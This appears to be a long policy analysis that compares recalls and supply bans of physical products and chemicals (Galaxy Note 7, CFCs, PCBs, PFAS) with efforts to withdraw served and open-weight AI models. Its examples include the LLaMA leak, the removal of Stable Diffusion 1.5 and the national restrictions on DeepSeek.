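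By 9 December 2016, Samsung said that American customers had returned more than 93% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 phones. That rate is unusually high for a consumer product. The phones were new and expensive, customers could get a refund or an exchange, network operators knew who their subscribers were, and airlines had banned the phone from flights. Samsung then announced an update that would stop the remaining American phones from charging or working as mobile devices.

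The remote switch therefore did not produce the high return rate. Samsung used it on the last few per cent of owners, who had kept the phone through months of warnings and refund offers. A switch is probably most valuable for reaching such owners, because another letter is unlikely to persuade them.

Samsung also needed network operators to send the update. Verizon, one of the largest in the United States, at first refused, saying that the update could leave customers with no way to call for help over the holidays. Verizon agreed to send it in January. An AI developer whose model runs on another company's cloud could meet the same objection from that company, particularly if a hospital or an emergency service used the model.

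A phone that never connected to a network could escape the update, but very few people want such a phone, so Samsung could expect to reach nearly all the phones still in use. Many people, however, run AI models offline, and some have a copy mainly for privacy.

### Served and open-weight models compared

The evidence points to four conditions that help a recall succeed. The two types of model differ on all of them.

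| Condition | Served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A list of holders | Developer or host has customer accounts | No full list, though a developer can require registration |
| A ready remedy | Often an older model or stronger safeguards | A corrected version that holders can ignore |
| A young product | Fewer customers depend on it | Fewer copies and derivatives exist |
| A remote switch | Yes | No |

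Withdrawing a model that runs only on its provider's servers is more complete than even the best car recall, because nobody can use the model once the servers stop running it. A Tesla parked in an underground garage keeps its old software until it next connects. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 cut off all its users within hours.

The remaining conditions still affect how disruptive a shutdown is. Customers will accept a shutdown order more readily if they can switch to a safe older model and have not yet built much around the new one. These are reasons to act early and have a replacement ready, but they do not limit how many copies the developer can switch off.

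An open-weight model looks more like a cheap household product recalled by press release. The developer can post a warning and publish a corrected version, and responsible companies will probably take notice. A developer that required registration could write to registered users directly, and CPSC's figures for direct notice suggest this might get a much better response. But a safer version is less attractive to anyone who downloaded the model for the ability that the developer removed.

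Age probably reduces recovery more for open-weight models than for cars. A ten-year-old car is harder to trace than a new one, but it is still a single car. A published model may have a few hundred copies on the day of its release and hundreds of thousands a year later, along with derivatives under other names. A developer who discovers a serious danger within hours of release has a small chance of limiting the spread, but almost none if the discovery comes several months later.

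These rates are not a reliable forecast for AI models. The 6% figure comes from heaters, toys and other physical goods. A bank's technical team would surely respond to a recall better than a parent with a cheap toy, and a criminal group would respond worse. The rates are more useful as a warning against optimism, because they come from products whose makers had legal duties, whose owners were often in danger and whose numbers could not grow.

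### The chance that one copy survives

Suppose that there are N copies of a model and that a recall reaches each of them with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all of them is r multiplied by itself N times, or r^N. The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore:

1 − r^N

With r = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the chance that at least one copy survives is above 99.99%. A 99% recall rate would be excellent for consumer goods, but it would still leave an average of ten copies out of a thousand. The table gives the chance of at least one surviving copy at a rate close to the average car recall, at 99%, and at the rate Tesla reported for its camera repair.

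| Chance of reaching each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 99.92% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |

Even Tesla's rate would probably miss at least one of 1,000 copies. A recall would need about a 99.93% chance of reaching each copy to have a 50% chance of reaching all 1,000. Popular models have far more copies than this, judging by the billions of downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family.

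The assumption of independence is unrealistic. If one cloud company stores 500 copies, a single order may remove them all. In the extreme case, all the copies share one switch that works 99% of the time, so the chance that any survive is 1%, however many there are. This is essentially the case for a served model, whose developer may run thousands of copies on different machines but controls them all from one place.

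Differences between holders matter more for open-weight models. If each holder has a different chance of complying, the chance of a complete recall is those chances multiplied together, so it can't be higher than the least cooperative holder's chance. Suppose 999 people are certain to delete their copies and one has only a 5% chance of doing so. On average, the recall removes more than 99.9% of copies, but there is a 95% chance that one survives. A criminal group that wants to keep a model is like that last holder, and better letters or easier instructions won't persuade it to delete its copy.

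### Why six in ten is useful for cars

A car recall can succeed without reaching every car. Suppose a fault in a million cars would injure about 100 people a year without a recall. If the manufacturer repairs 60% of the cars, and they are driven much like the others, there will be about 40 injuries a year. Each repair prevents some harm whatever the other owners do, because an unrepaired car cannot make a repaired one faulty again.

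Anyone who still has a model file after a recall can copy it. Even if a recall deleted 99% of 200,000 copies, 2,000 would remain, and their holders could replace all the deleted ones by each sharing the file with 99 other people. A single holder could also make this possible by uploading the file to a website. The number of copies left after a recall is therefore a poor guide to how many there will be a month later.

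Whether this ruins the recall depends on the danger. Suppose a model often recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and hospitals use it without knowing about the fault. Each hospital that deletes its copy protects its own patients and has no reason to download the model again, while a copy left on a hobbyist's laptop would do little harm. Harm falls roughly in proportion to the number of copies in use, as it does with cars, so a recall that reached 60% of hospitals would be well worth doing.

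Suppose an AI model helps people make a biological weapon. Most holders never intended to misuse it, so deleting their copies directly prevents very little harm. The risk depends on whether the few people who would misuse it can still get a copy. A recall that removed 99% of copies might do almost nothing to stop them if the file remained easy to find, or if they were among the holders who ignored the notice.

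People who say that published weights cannot be recalled usually have the second kind of danger in mind, and the arithmetic supports them. It does not show that asking holders to delete a faulty model is pointless. Product regulators would reject that argument for a car with bad brakes, and it is no better for an AI model that makes dangerous mistakes when its users want it to work properly.

### What someone would need to measure

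The survival formula has two unknowns, the number of lasting copies and the chance of reaching each one. Download totals are a poor measure of how many lasting copies exist. Researchers could get a better estimate if they started by asking a sample of companies, universities and individual users how many separate copies they keep, where they keep them and whether they have backups. A company that forgets about its backups could delete a model from its servers in good faith and restore it by accident a year later.

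It would also help to know how concentrated the use is. If ten cloud companies handled 95% of an open-weight model's use, a regulator could protect most ordinary users from a faulty model by contacting those companies, even if thousands of private copies survived. Contacting them would achieve much less if most of the use were on private machines. The cloud companies probably already have some of these figures, at least for the models they offer directly.

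Developers could test the chance of reaching each copy without waiting for a disaster. A developer that finds an ordinary but real fault in a registered model could send a direct message to a random half of its users asking them to delete the old version, and rely on a public notice for the other half. It could then ask a sample from both groups what they did. This would avoid the main weakness of CPSC's comparison, which is that the firms that could contact their buyers may have sold different kinds of product from the firms that couldn't.

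Self-reported answers would not be enough on their own. A car dealer sees the car it repairs, but someone who says they have deleted a file may have another copy, and it is nearly impossible to prove that no copy exists. Researchers could inspect the systems of companies that agreed to it, but those companies would be unusually cooperative, so the trial would measure how well a recall works among willing users and give only an upper limit for everyone else.

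For malicious use, the most informative figure would be how quickly a model becomes available again after its removal. Researchers could record how long the first new copy takes to appear, how many people download it, and how much effort a newcomer needs to find one. If copies of most withdrawn models were easy to find within days, recalling them from users would do little against criminals, even if the great majority of holders complied. But a recall that reached most holders might keep the model from people who did not already have it if new copies were rare and hard to find.

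## Whether cutting off supply works: CFCs, PCBs and removed AI models

People who want to ban the distribution of a dangerous AI model expect a few model hubs and cloud companies to do most of the enforcement. Governments have tried something similar with dangerous chemicals by closing the factories that made them. We have decades of evidence on two of these bans, one on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and the other on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic oils used in electrical equipment.

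The bans on CFCs and PCBs ended nearly all legal production, but large amounts of both chemicals are still in use. Companies and governments have removed or restricted a few AI models, though nobody has measured the results nearly as carefully.

### How governments stopped CFC production

Manufacturers once used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The gases drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit these chemicals. According to ACHR News' *The 1990s*, the treaty originally called for a 50% cut in CFC production by 1998.

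Governments later replaced the cut with a full phase-out. Richer countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with exemptions for a few uses that had no good substitute, such as asthma inhalers. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

The CFC phase-out was easier because a few companies controlled the supply. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe the American company DuPont as the world's dominant producer and argue that regulation offered it and a few others new, more profitable markets as CFCs were becoming less profitable. The producers opposed a treaty at first, then supported it and raced to sell substitutes, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

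*Du Pont*, a critical report by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the head of Du Pont's CFC division, who saw "a tremendous market potential" in CFC substitutes because customers worldwide were buying $3 billion of CFCs and regulation was about to eliminate 70% of those sales.

The treaty also gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting to them. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer places to buy or sell CFCs.

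The treaty's Multilateral Fund gave money to poorer countries. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, explains that the fund compensated CFC producers for lost revenue and for closing their plants early. China put part of its money into a new plant that made HFC-134a, a substitute coolant. A few multinational companies initially controlled patents on the substitutes, so without this help a ban could have left poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers.

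The fund still operates. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering, and the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992.

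### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the concentration in the air of CFC-11, a banned chemical that factories used to make insulating foam, fell about half as fast after 2012 as before. Scientists had expected the decline to keep speeding up, because countries had reported almost no production since 2006 and old products would leak less over time.

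The measurements also suggested where the extra gas came from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. In air samples from an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. They warned that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs many of the monitoring stations, gives later estimates that allow for such changes:

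| Period | World emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The global figures could be off by about 10,000 tonnes in either direction. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* attributes at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Researchers used wind data to trace polluted air back from stations in eastern Asia, and located most of eastern China's increase in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the global increase, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

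China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. In 2018 Chinese inspectors checked 1,172 companies that made polyether, an ingredient of foam, and found ten small ones using some CFC-11. They seized 29.9 tonnes of illegally made CFC-11 during the campaign. Eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, so the seizures were less than half of one per cent of one year's extra emissions. Inspectors would probably not have realised the scale of the problem without the air measurements.

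Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The public exposure probably caused much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, since production in eastern China seems to have started falling in 2017.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, offer a different explanation for part of the rise. Refrigerators and buildings containing old foam were reaching the end of their lives, and scrapping or demolishing them releases CFC-11. The paper's model, run with no illegal production, gives emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018, and at most about 56,000, compared with 69,000 estimated from air measurements.

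Old foam could therefore explain some of the increase, but it doesn't fit the other evidence well. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, rose and fell at about the same time. Scrapping old foam would not cause this pattern. The illegal production was probably real but smaller than some estimates suggest.

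The supply ban survived this episode, but only after about five years of higher emissions and with the help of unusually good evidence. All CFC-11 emissions eventually mix into the same atmosphere, so 13 remote stations can detect a change in the world total. But the network of ground stations is shrinking, according to a World Meteorological Organization warning reported in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

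Legal exemptions can also undermine a supply ban. The Montreal Protocol still lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because governments assumed that very little would escape. Scientists had estimated losses at 0.5% of the amount produced, but IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports a 2026 projection of 3.6%. Losses on this scale could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar and tropical regions by 6 to 11 years.

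### The CFCs still in walls and refrigerators

The Montreal Protocol ended the supply of new CFCs but did not require owners to give up products that already contained them. In 2008 the world's buildings and equipment still held about 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11, mostly in foam. Researchers call this stock a "bank".

Liu and colleagues estimate that the CFC-11 bank shrank from 1.27 million tonnes in 2010 to about 680,000 in 2025. By that estimate, more than half of the CFC-11 in use when the global ban took effect was still there 15 years later. The 2025 figure could be anywhere from 350,000 to 950,000 tonnes, because nobody knows exactly how long buildings last or what happens to their foam after demolition. Illegal production would have added to the bank.

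Policymakers deliberately left the banks in place. climatechange.ie's *Emissions of several ozone-depleting chemicals are larger than expected* explains that early analyses suggested the banks were too small to do much damage. Later research found more CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the banks than official assessments had suggested, partly because countries seem to have underreported their production, according to Cooling Post.

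Governments could still act on this stock. Liu and colleagues calculate that collecting old foam and destroying 85% of the CFC-11 in it, starting in 2025, would have halved emissions from 2025 to 2100. Starting in 2030 would cut them by 42%. Crews can collect the foam because a refrigerator or a wall panel stays in one place until someone throws it away or knocks it down.

### PCBs, long after production ended

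PCBs resist heat and conduct electricity poorly, which made them useful in electrical equipment such as transformers and capacitors. They also cause cancer and build up in the environment. Many countries banned them in the late 1970s. Factories made about 1.3 million tonnes between 1929 and 1990, according to a presentation by Weber (2025), and some of it went into paints and window sealants, where it is easy to overlook.

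The bans stopped production but left much of the equipment running. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004, sets two deadlines for dealing with it. Countries should make "determined efforts" to find equipment containing PCBs and take it out of use by 2025, and to manage the waste safely by 2028 (Harte, 2025, *PCBs elimination goals under the scope of the Stockholm Convention*). Because countries are only required to try, they can miss both dates without clearly breaking the treaty.

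Progress on eliminating PCBs is poor. The Hill's *Nations lag on global commitments to eliminate hazardous PCB compounds* reports a 2022 study by American, Canadian and Czech researchers, who found that 42% of the treaty's members did not know how much PCB stock they had or where it was. They estimated that more than 10 million tonnes of material containing PCBs remained, far more than the total amount of pure PCBs ever produced, because the estimate includes contaminated oil and equipment. They judged that at most 30% of countries were on track for 2028.

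More recent reports suggest little improvement. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), which covers environmental talks, reported a treaty official's statement that year that only a few countries had reported a complete inventory of their PCB waste. By April 2025 both goals seemed "out of reach", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Countries were due to report again in 2026.

Czechia and the Canadian province of Ontario did much better, cutting their stocks of pure PCBs by 99% in about ten years. The United States, which has not ratified the treaty, had cut its stock by only about 3%. Governments can therefore remove an old stock if they know where it is and make its owners act. Transformers are heavy, stay in one place and usually belong to power companies. The 42% of treaty members without a full inventory had trouble even with objects like these, so an inventory of copied model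 files seems impossible.

### The leak of LLaMA

The first well-known attempt to pull back a language model followed a leak. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later someone posted a link to the whole set on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download files from each other's computers, so there was no central website that could delete the models.

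Meta's programme for researchers, like the exemption for chemical raw materials, relied on approved users to prevent any leaks. A factory that leaks a few per cent of its chemicals still contains the rest, but one leaked copy of a model was enough to supply everyone.

Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. A cooperative platform can remove many copies at once. In a notice dated 20 March 2023, Meta told GitHub that most of the copies users had made of one project infringed Meta's rights as much as the original did, so GitHub acted against all 403 connected projects (GitHub, 2023).

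But the model remained available. In June, two US senators wrote that it was open to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Mondaq's *LLaMA Drama* also reports that users got the second-smallest version running on a MacBook, and that Alpaca, a derivative from Stanford University, could run on a phone.

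The takedowns may still have reduced casual use, but there seems to be no public count of how many people used the leaked files before and after them. Any later drop in use would also be hard to attribute to the takedowns, because in July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a better model that most businesses could use legally. This gave people a good reason to abandon the leaked model even if they could still find it.

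### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024, the company Runway took down the Hugging Face page where it had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working. When a user asked for help on Hugging Face's forum, another user recommended a page with the same contents.

Copying the model had taken very little effort. *sd1.5backup*, a private archive of Runway's files made by the user hyliu, is 15.2 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers a file that is "hash-identical" to Runway's, meaning that the two files have the same mathematical fingerprint.

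The replacement recommended on the forum was online by early September 2024, on an account that lists a single member. Its Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025. The page does not state the period, but the site normally displays the past month's downloads. If so, people and programs were still downloading the model millions of times a month more than a year after its removal.

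Downloads fell by 37% between those two dates, but Runway's decision is unlikely to be the reason, since both counts date from well after it. By then the model was several generations out of date. Determining whether the removal had any effect would require a count from the summer of 2024.

This case is also weaker evidence against a legal ban than it first appears. Runway removed its own page, but no authority told Hugging Face to reject other copies, and the model's licence allowed people to share it. Under a ban, Hugging Face could have used the file's fingerprint to block every exact copy. Whoever ran the replacement page would have needed to alter the file or move to another site, and some of those millions of downloads would surely not have happened.

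### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments began restricting the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after it released its R1 model. After Italy banned the app, authorities in 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations. Nover's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reports that South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February, but DeepSeek's website still worked. The Dutch government later banned civil servants from using the app, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

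These measures mainly concerned privacy and government security, and they applied to the hosted version. None of them removed the weights from the internet, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban on weights would work, but they provide some about whether national restrictions reduce the use of a popular AI service.

Worldwide download figures are weak evidence that the restrictions on DeepSeek failed. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*, written by one of the people behind that research, points out that the growth coincided with the greatest regulatory pressure. But R1 had made DeepSeek famous overnight, so downloads would have soared from a low base in any case, and the restrictions covered only some countries.

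The regional figures look better. Microsoft's researchers estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but found that it was little used in North America and Europe. *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the low Western share to regulation.

DeepSeek's share in Italy might have stayed low without any ban, so the low share doesn't show that the ban worked. Westerners could already use ChatGPT and its rivals, while people in several of the countries where DeepSeek did well have trouble getting American services. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, DeepSeek was also often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

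Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) describes better data for this question. Two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, collected monthly visits to 20 AI websites from 135 countries between April 2024 and May 2025. The Italian and South Korean restrictions began during this period, so someone could compare visits from Italy with visits from a similar country that imposed no restrictions, such as Spain. The comparison would miss organisations that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them privately, as the RAND researchers acknowledge.

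### Four conditions for a supply ban

The CFC ban succeeded under conditions that fit the training of new AI models fairly well and the copying of old ones badly.

| Condition | CFCs | Training a new leading model | Copying a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, at first | Yes, in a few countries | No |
| Costly production | Mostly | Yes, but cheaper routes exist | No |
| Good substitutes | Yes | For ordinary users | For ordinary users |
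| Detectable violations | Yes, through the air | Partly | Only for public copies |

**Few producers.** A few dozen companies at most can train a model near the frontier, so a government could identify and inspect them. They work in competing countries, mainly the United States and China, and no treaty yet binds them all. Once a model is published, anyone who has the files can supply it. CEPS wants the EU to impose legal duties on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, because most files pass through them. Such rules would reduce the number of suppliers somewhat and affect most casual users, but determined users could still share files through BitTorrent, as happened with LLaMA.

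A large CFC plant is expensive and hard to hide, but Liu and colleagues note that small operations making as little as 100 tonnes a year can produce low-grade CFC-11 for foam. This may explain how illegal production went on for years. AI models can also be produced relatively cheaply. According to Digital Rights Monitor, DeepSeek said that training its V3 model took less than $6 million worth of computing power, a small fraction of what other leading developers spend. Fine-tuning somebody else's weights costs far less, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing, whatever its developer spent on it.

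**Good substitutes.** The companies that made refrigerators and foam wanted something that cooled or insulated, and chemicals other than CFCs could do that. Most users of a banned AI model would also accept a safe one of similar quality, though the continued popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that some would keep using the old one for years, especially if they had built tools around it. Someone who wants help writing malicious software would not accept a safe substitute, whereas no large group of CFC users wanted to cause the harm that the ban was meant to prevent.

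**Detectable violations.** Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 from thousands of kilometres away without anyone's permission. Large training runs also leave some evidence because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but an outsider can't easily tell what a data centre is computing. Hubs can spot exact copies on their own sites, but a copy that moves between two private computers or runs offline leaves nothing for a regulator to measure.

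Paying for compliance would also work better with developers who train models than with people who hold copies. The Multilateral Fund helped to close CFC plants in poorer countries by paying the producers, and a government or an international fund could similarly pay a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private. Paying people to delete their copies would be pointless, because they could take the money and keep a backup.

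People drafting a treaty to limit the training or first publication of dangerous models could learn a good deal from the Montreal Protocol. The treaty would need the main producing countries as members, a penalty for countries that stay out, and inspections in place of air measurements. The protocol is a poor guide for withdrawing a model that is already public. Its members could limit the supply of CFCs by controlling factories, but anyone who has a public model's files can make more copies.

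### Measuring whether removal reduces use

It is still unclear how much a supply ban reduces the use of a published model. The LLaMA and Stable Diffusion cases show only that copies survive. Supporters of a ban expect this, but claim that far fewer people would use the copies.

To test whether removing a model reduces its use, researchers would need to measure its use before and after the removal, counting every copy and derivative they could find. They would also need to track similar models that stayed up, because most models are used less as they age. Suppose a model has a million downloads a month before its removal, and all its remaining copies together have 600,000 a month six months later. If downloads of similar models fell from a million to 800,000 over the same period, the removal cut downloads by a quarter, from the expected 800,000 to 600,000.

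Hugging Face probably holds most of the data for this calculation. It has download counts from before a model's page disappeared, and it could use file fingerprints to find the exact copies that replaced it. Cloud companies could report how much computing their customers used on the models they list. Neither source would show use on private machines, and a fall in downloads may simply mean that everyone who wanted the model already had it, so researchers would also have to survey users.

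The result could also depend on who orders the removal. A developer that deletes a model's page leaves other hosts free to offer the model, while a legal ban would threaten those hosts with penalties. The most useful test would therefore be the first time a government orders several large hubs to remove the same model. Researchers would have to start recording downloads before the order took effect, because a page's download figures can disappear when the page is removed.

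## How long the remaining stock matters: PFAS and old AI models

Even a perfect supply ban would leave people with the copies of a model they already had. Those copies could matter for months or decades, depending on how fast people stop using them and whether they stay dangerous. The best evidence on a long-lasting stock comes from per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of industrial chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, food packaging and firefighting foam.

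American production of the two best-known PFAS, PFOS and PFOA, began to wind down in 2000. Their levels in most people's blood have since fallen substantially, but some sites remain badly polluted, and newer PFAS have appeared as replacements.

### Why PFAS outlast their production

Every PFAS molecule has at least one carbon atom that holds as many fluorine atoms as it can. The bond between carbon and fluorine is one of the strongest in chemistry, so the molecules don't break down readily (Pew Charitable Trusts, *PFAS Pose a Serious Threat to Human Health*, 2026). The most durable kinds may last several thousand years in the environment, according to the earth-science magazine Eos.

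PFAS also move easily through water and keep coming into contact with people and animals, a chemist at the University of Minnesota explains in *Despite 3M's phase-out, problem of cleaning up PFAS remains* (Johnson, 2022). PCBs, by contrast, tend to stick to particles, so mud has buried some of the PCBs that reached the Great Lakes.

The human body clears PFAS slowly. In June 2019, Tokyo's government stopped drawing tap water from polluted wells in the west of the city. Lyu, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *High serum PFAS levels in a population after exposure through drinking water*, tested the blood of the same 17 women in 2020 and again three years later. From the two readings, they calculated that the level of PFOS falls by half in 3.9 years and the level of PFOA in 8.0 years.

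Those figures are probably too high, because the women were still taking in small amounts from other sources, such as food. When the researchers subtracted the typical level in Japanese people, the half-lives dropped to 2.7 years for PFOS and 5.1 years for PFOA. Seventeen women aged 53 to 83 are a small and unusual sample, but studies elsewhere also give half-lives of several years. Among 26 retired workers from the American manufacturer 3M, the average PFOS level fell from 799 to 403 nanograms per millilitre over about five years, according to *Half-Life of Serum Elimination of Perfluorooctanesulfonate, Perfluorohexanesulfonate, and Perfluorooctanoate*.

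3M announced in 2000 that it would phase out both PFOS and PFOA. It was the only American producer of PFOS and stopped making it in 2002, according to *Polyfluoroalkyl Chemicals in the U.S. Population*. Other companies, including DuPont, phased out PFOA much later.

### The fall in exposure

The longest American record comes from a national health survey. The median level of PFOS in the blood of women of child-bearing age fell by about 90%, from 24 nanograms per millilitre in 1999–2000 to 2.3 in 2017–2020, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Biomonitoring* (2025). Levels also fell among the most heavily exposed women, with the 95th percentile dropping from 50 to 8.0.

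*Evaluating Legacy and Emerging PFAS in Human Blood* (Kudzin, Dodds and colleagues, 2026) looked at a wider range of compounds in 156 blood samples from 2003 to 2021. *Older Forever Chemicals Plunge in Blood Tests as New Replacements Quietly Emerge* (DeFusco, 2026), an account from the researchers' university, reports that combined levels of ten well-known PFAS dropped by more than 80%.

The samples came from patients, their healthy siblings and unrelated volunteers recruited for a project on autoimmune disease. These participants do not represent the country, and their PFAS levels were higher than the national average. The national survey supports the general trend, although the size of the fall varies a lot between compounds. *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) exposure in the U.S. population* (Botelho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) reports declines of 16% to 87% for four older PFAS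 since 1999–2000.

PFAS levels have also declined in the open ocean. The Faroe Islands keep an archive of tissue from pilot whales, which feed far from land and near the top of the food chain. A team led by Jennifer Sun of Harvard University measured PFAS in the livers of nearly 150 of these whales. They used only young males so that differences in age and breeding would not distort the results. The team measured both individual PFAS and total organofluorine, which includes PFAS that ordinary tests miss.

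That total peaked around 2011 and had fallen by more than 60% by 2023, according to Mongabay's *Lower levels of PFAS forever chemicals in North Atlantic whales* (2026). The peak came roughly ten years after the phase-out began because ocean currents took time to carry the chemicals from the coast. Accounts of the delay differ. The Analytical Scientist's *Is the PFAS Tide Beginning to Turn?* (2026) dates the peak of the older compounds to the early 2000s, and Eos reports that the team's model estimated a lag of 10 to 20 years between production and detection in whales.

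PFOS fell sooner in seabirds, with levels in northern gannet eggs peaking in the 1990s and dropping rapidly around the time of 3M's withdrawal, according to *Half a Century of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Northern Gannet Eggs*. None of these studies is an experiment, but it is hard to think of anything other than the phase-out that would lower PFOS in American women, Atlantic whales and gannet eggs within a couple of decades.

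Nearly all Americans still have low levels of PFAS in their blood. In a survey from August 2021 to August 2023 by CDC, the US public-health agency, laboratories detected the main form of PFOS in 2,536 of 2,551 blood samples. Botelho and colleagues found the four older PFAS in more than 96% of Americans aged 12 to 19. Some of them were born after manufacturers began to change production, so the old stock is still reaching new people.

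### Places that stayed contaminated

A town can have a serious problem that doesn't show up in a national median. In Parchment, Michigan, a paper mill that closed in 2000 had dumped waste containing PFAS in a landfill. In 2018 officials found 1,600 nanograms of PFAS per litre in the city's wells, and the city switched to another water supply.

For *Elevated per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFASs) in tap water and serum*, Bauer, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) took blood and water samples there in 2020 and 2021. They compared 39 people who had drunk city water for at least a year with 41 who had used private wells, according to The New Lede's *Even long after close of polluting paper mill, study finds area residents*. Every blood sample contained PFOS and PFOA. The city-water group had 15 times as much PFOA and five times as much PFOS as the private-well group.

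Michigan State University (2025), whose researchers took part in the study, reports that levels remained elevated three years after the switch to clean water. That fits the half-lives measured in Tokyo, which imply that perhaps half of the PFOS in someone's blood would remain after three years. The study could not measure the rate of decline in Parchment because it had no blood samples from before the switch. The private wells also contained some PFAS, so a comparison with people drinking clean water would probably have shown a larger gap.

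Sometimes nobody knows that a stock exists. The Swedish military had used firefighting foam at an airfield near the town of Ronneby since the 1980s. *Transplacental transfer efficiency of perfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) after long-term exposure* (Norén et al., 2025) reports that the town discovered the pollution only in December 2013 and immediately shut the affected waterworks. Residents had about a hundred times as much PFOS in their blood as people in a neighbouring municipality.

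A single fire may pollute a stream for decades. In September 2024 the environmental scientist Ian Wright took water from a roadside drain in Australia's Blue Mountains, near the site of a 1992 petrol-tanker fire. It contained 2,300 nanograms of PFOS per litre, according to his submission to the NSW Parliament. Wright reports in *Historical accidents show just how long 'forever chemicals' last* that this is 250 to 300 times the Australian limit for drinking water, and that nobody is known to have cleaned up the site.

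The tanker fire may not be the only source of the contamination. WaterNSW (2025), the state's bulk water supplier, lists two crash sites and a fire station as possible sources, and Wright, Matheson and colleagues (2026) say in *Contamination of two drinking water catchments* that the exact cause remains unclear.

In Parchment, Ronneby and Tokyo, the authorities protected people by changing where the water came from, without first having to remove the PFAS from the ground. Better protection for potential victims could likewise reduce harm from an AI model even if the number of copies stayed the same. But the copies could still cause harm if that protection failed.

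### What replaced the old chemicals

Manufacturers replaced PFOS and PFOA partly with other PFAS. Concentrations of one of these, C4 FASA, rose by about 7% a year in pilot whales between 2001 and 2023, more than quadrupling over the period. Mongabay reports that recent studies suggest it may be as toxic as the chemicals it replaced. Campaigners call such replacements "regrettable substitution".

Kudzin and colleagues found several newer PFAS increasing in American blood, including 9Cl-PF3ONS, a chlorinated substitute for PFOS. Botelho and colleagues had already estimated that 8% of Americans had detectable levels of 9Cl-PF3ONS, although DeFusco writes that, to the knowledge of Kudzin's team, nobody had detected it in Americans' blood before. Its source and the danger it poses at these levels are still unknown.

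A test for a fixed list of chemicals can therefore show a large improvement while people's total exposure changes much less. The total in whales fell along with the older PFAS, which suggests that the newer ones have mostly not reached the open ocean. But *Combining Advanced Analytical Methodologies to Uncover Suspect PFAS and Fluorinated Pharmaceutical Contributions* notes that unidentified organofluorine in human blood appears to have increased in recent years even as PFOS and PFOA declined.

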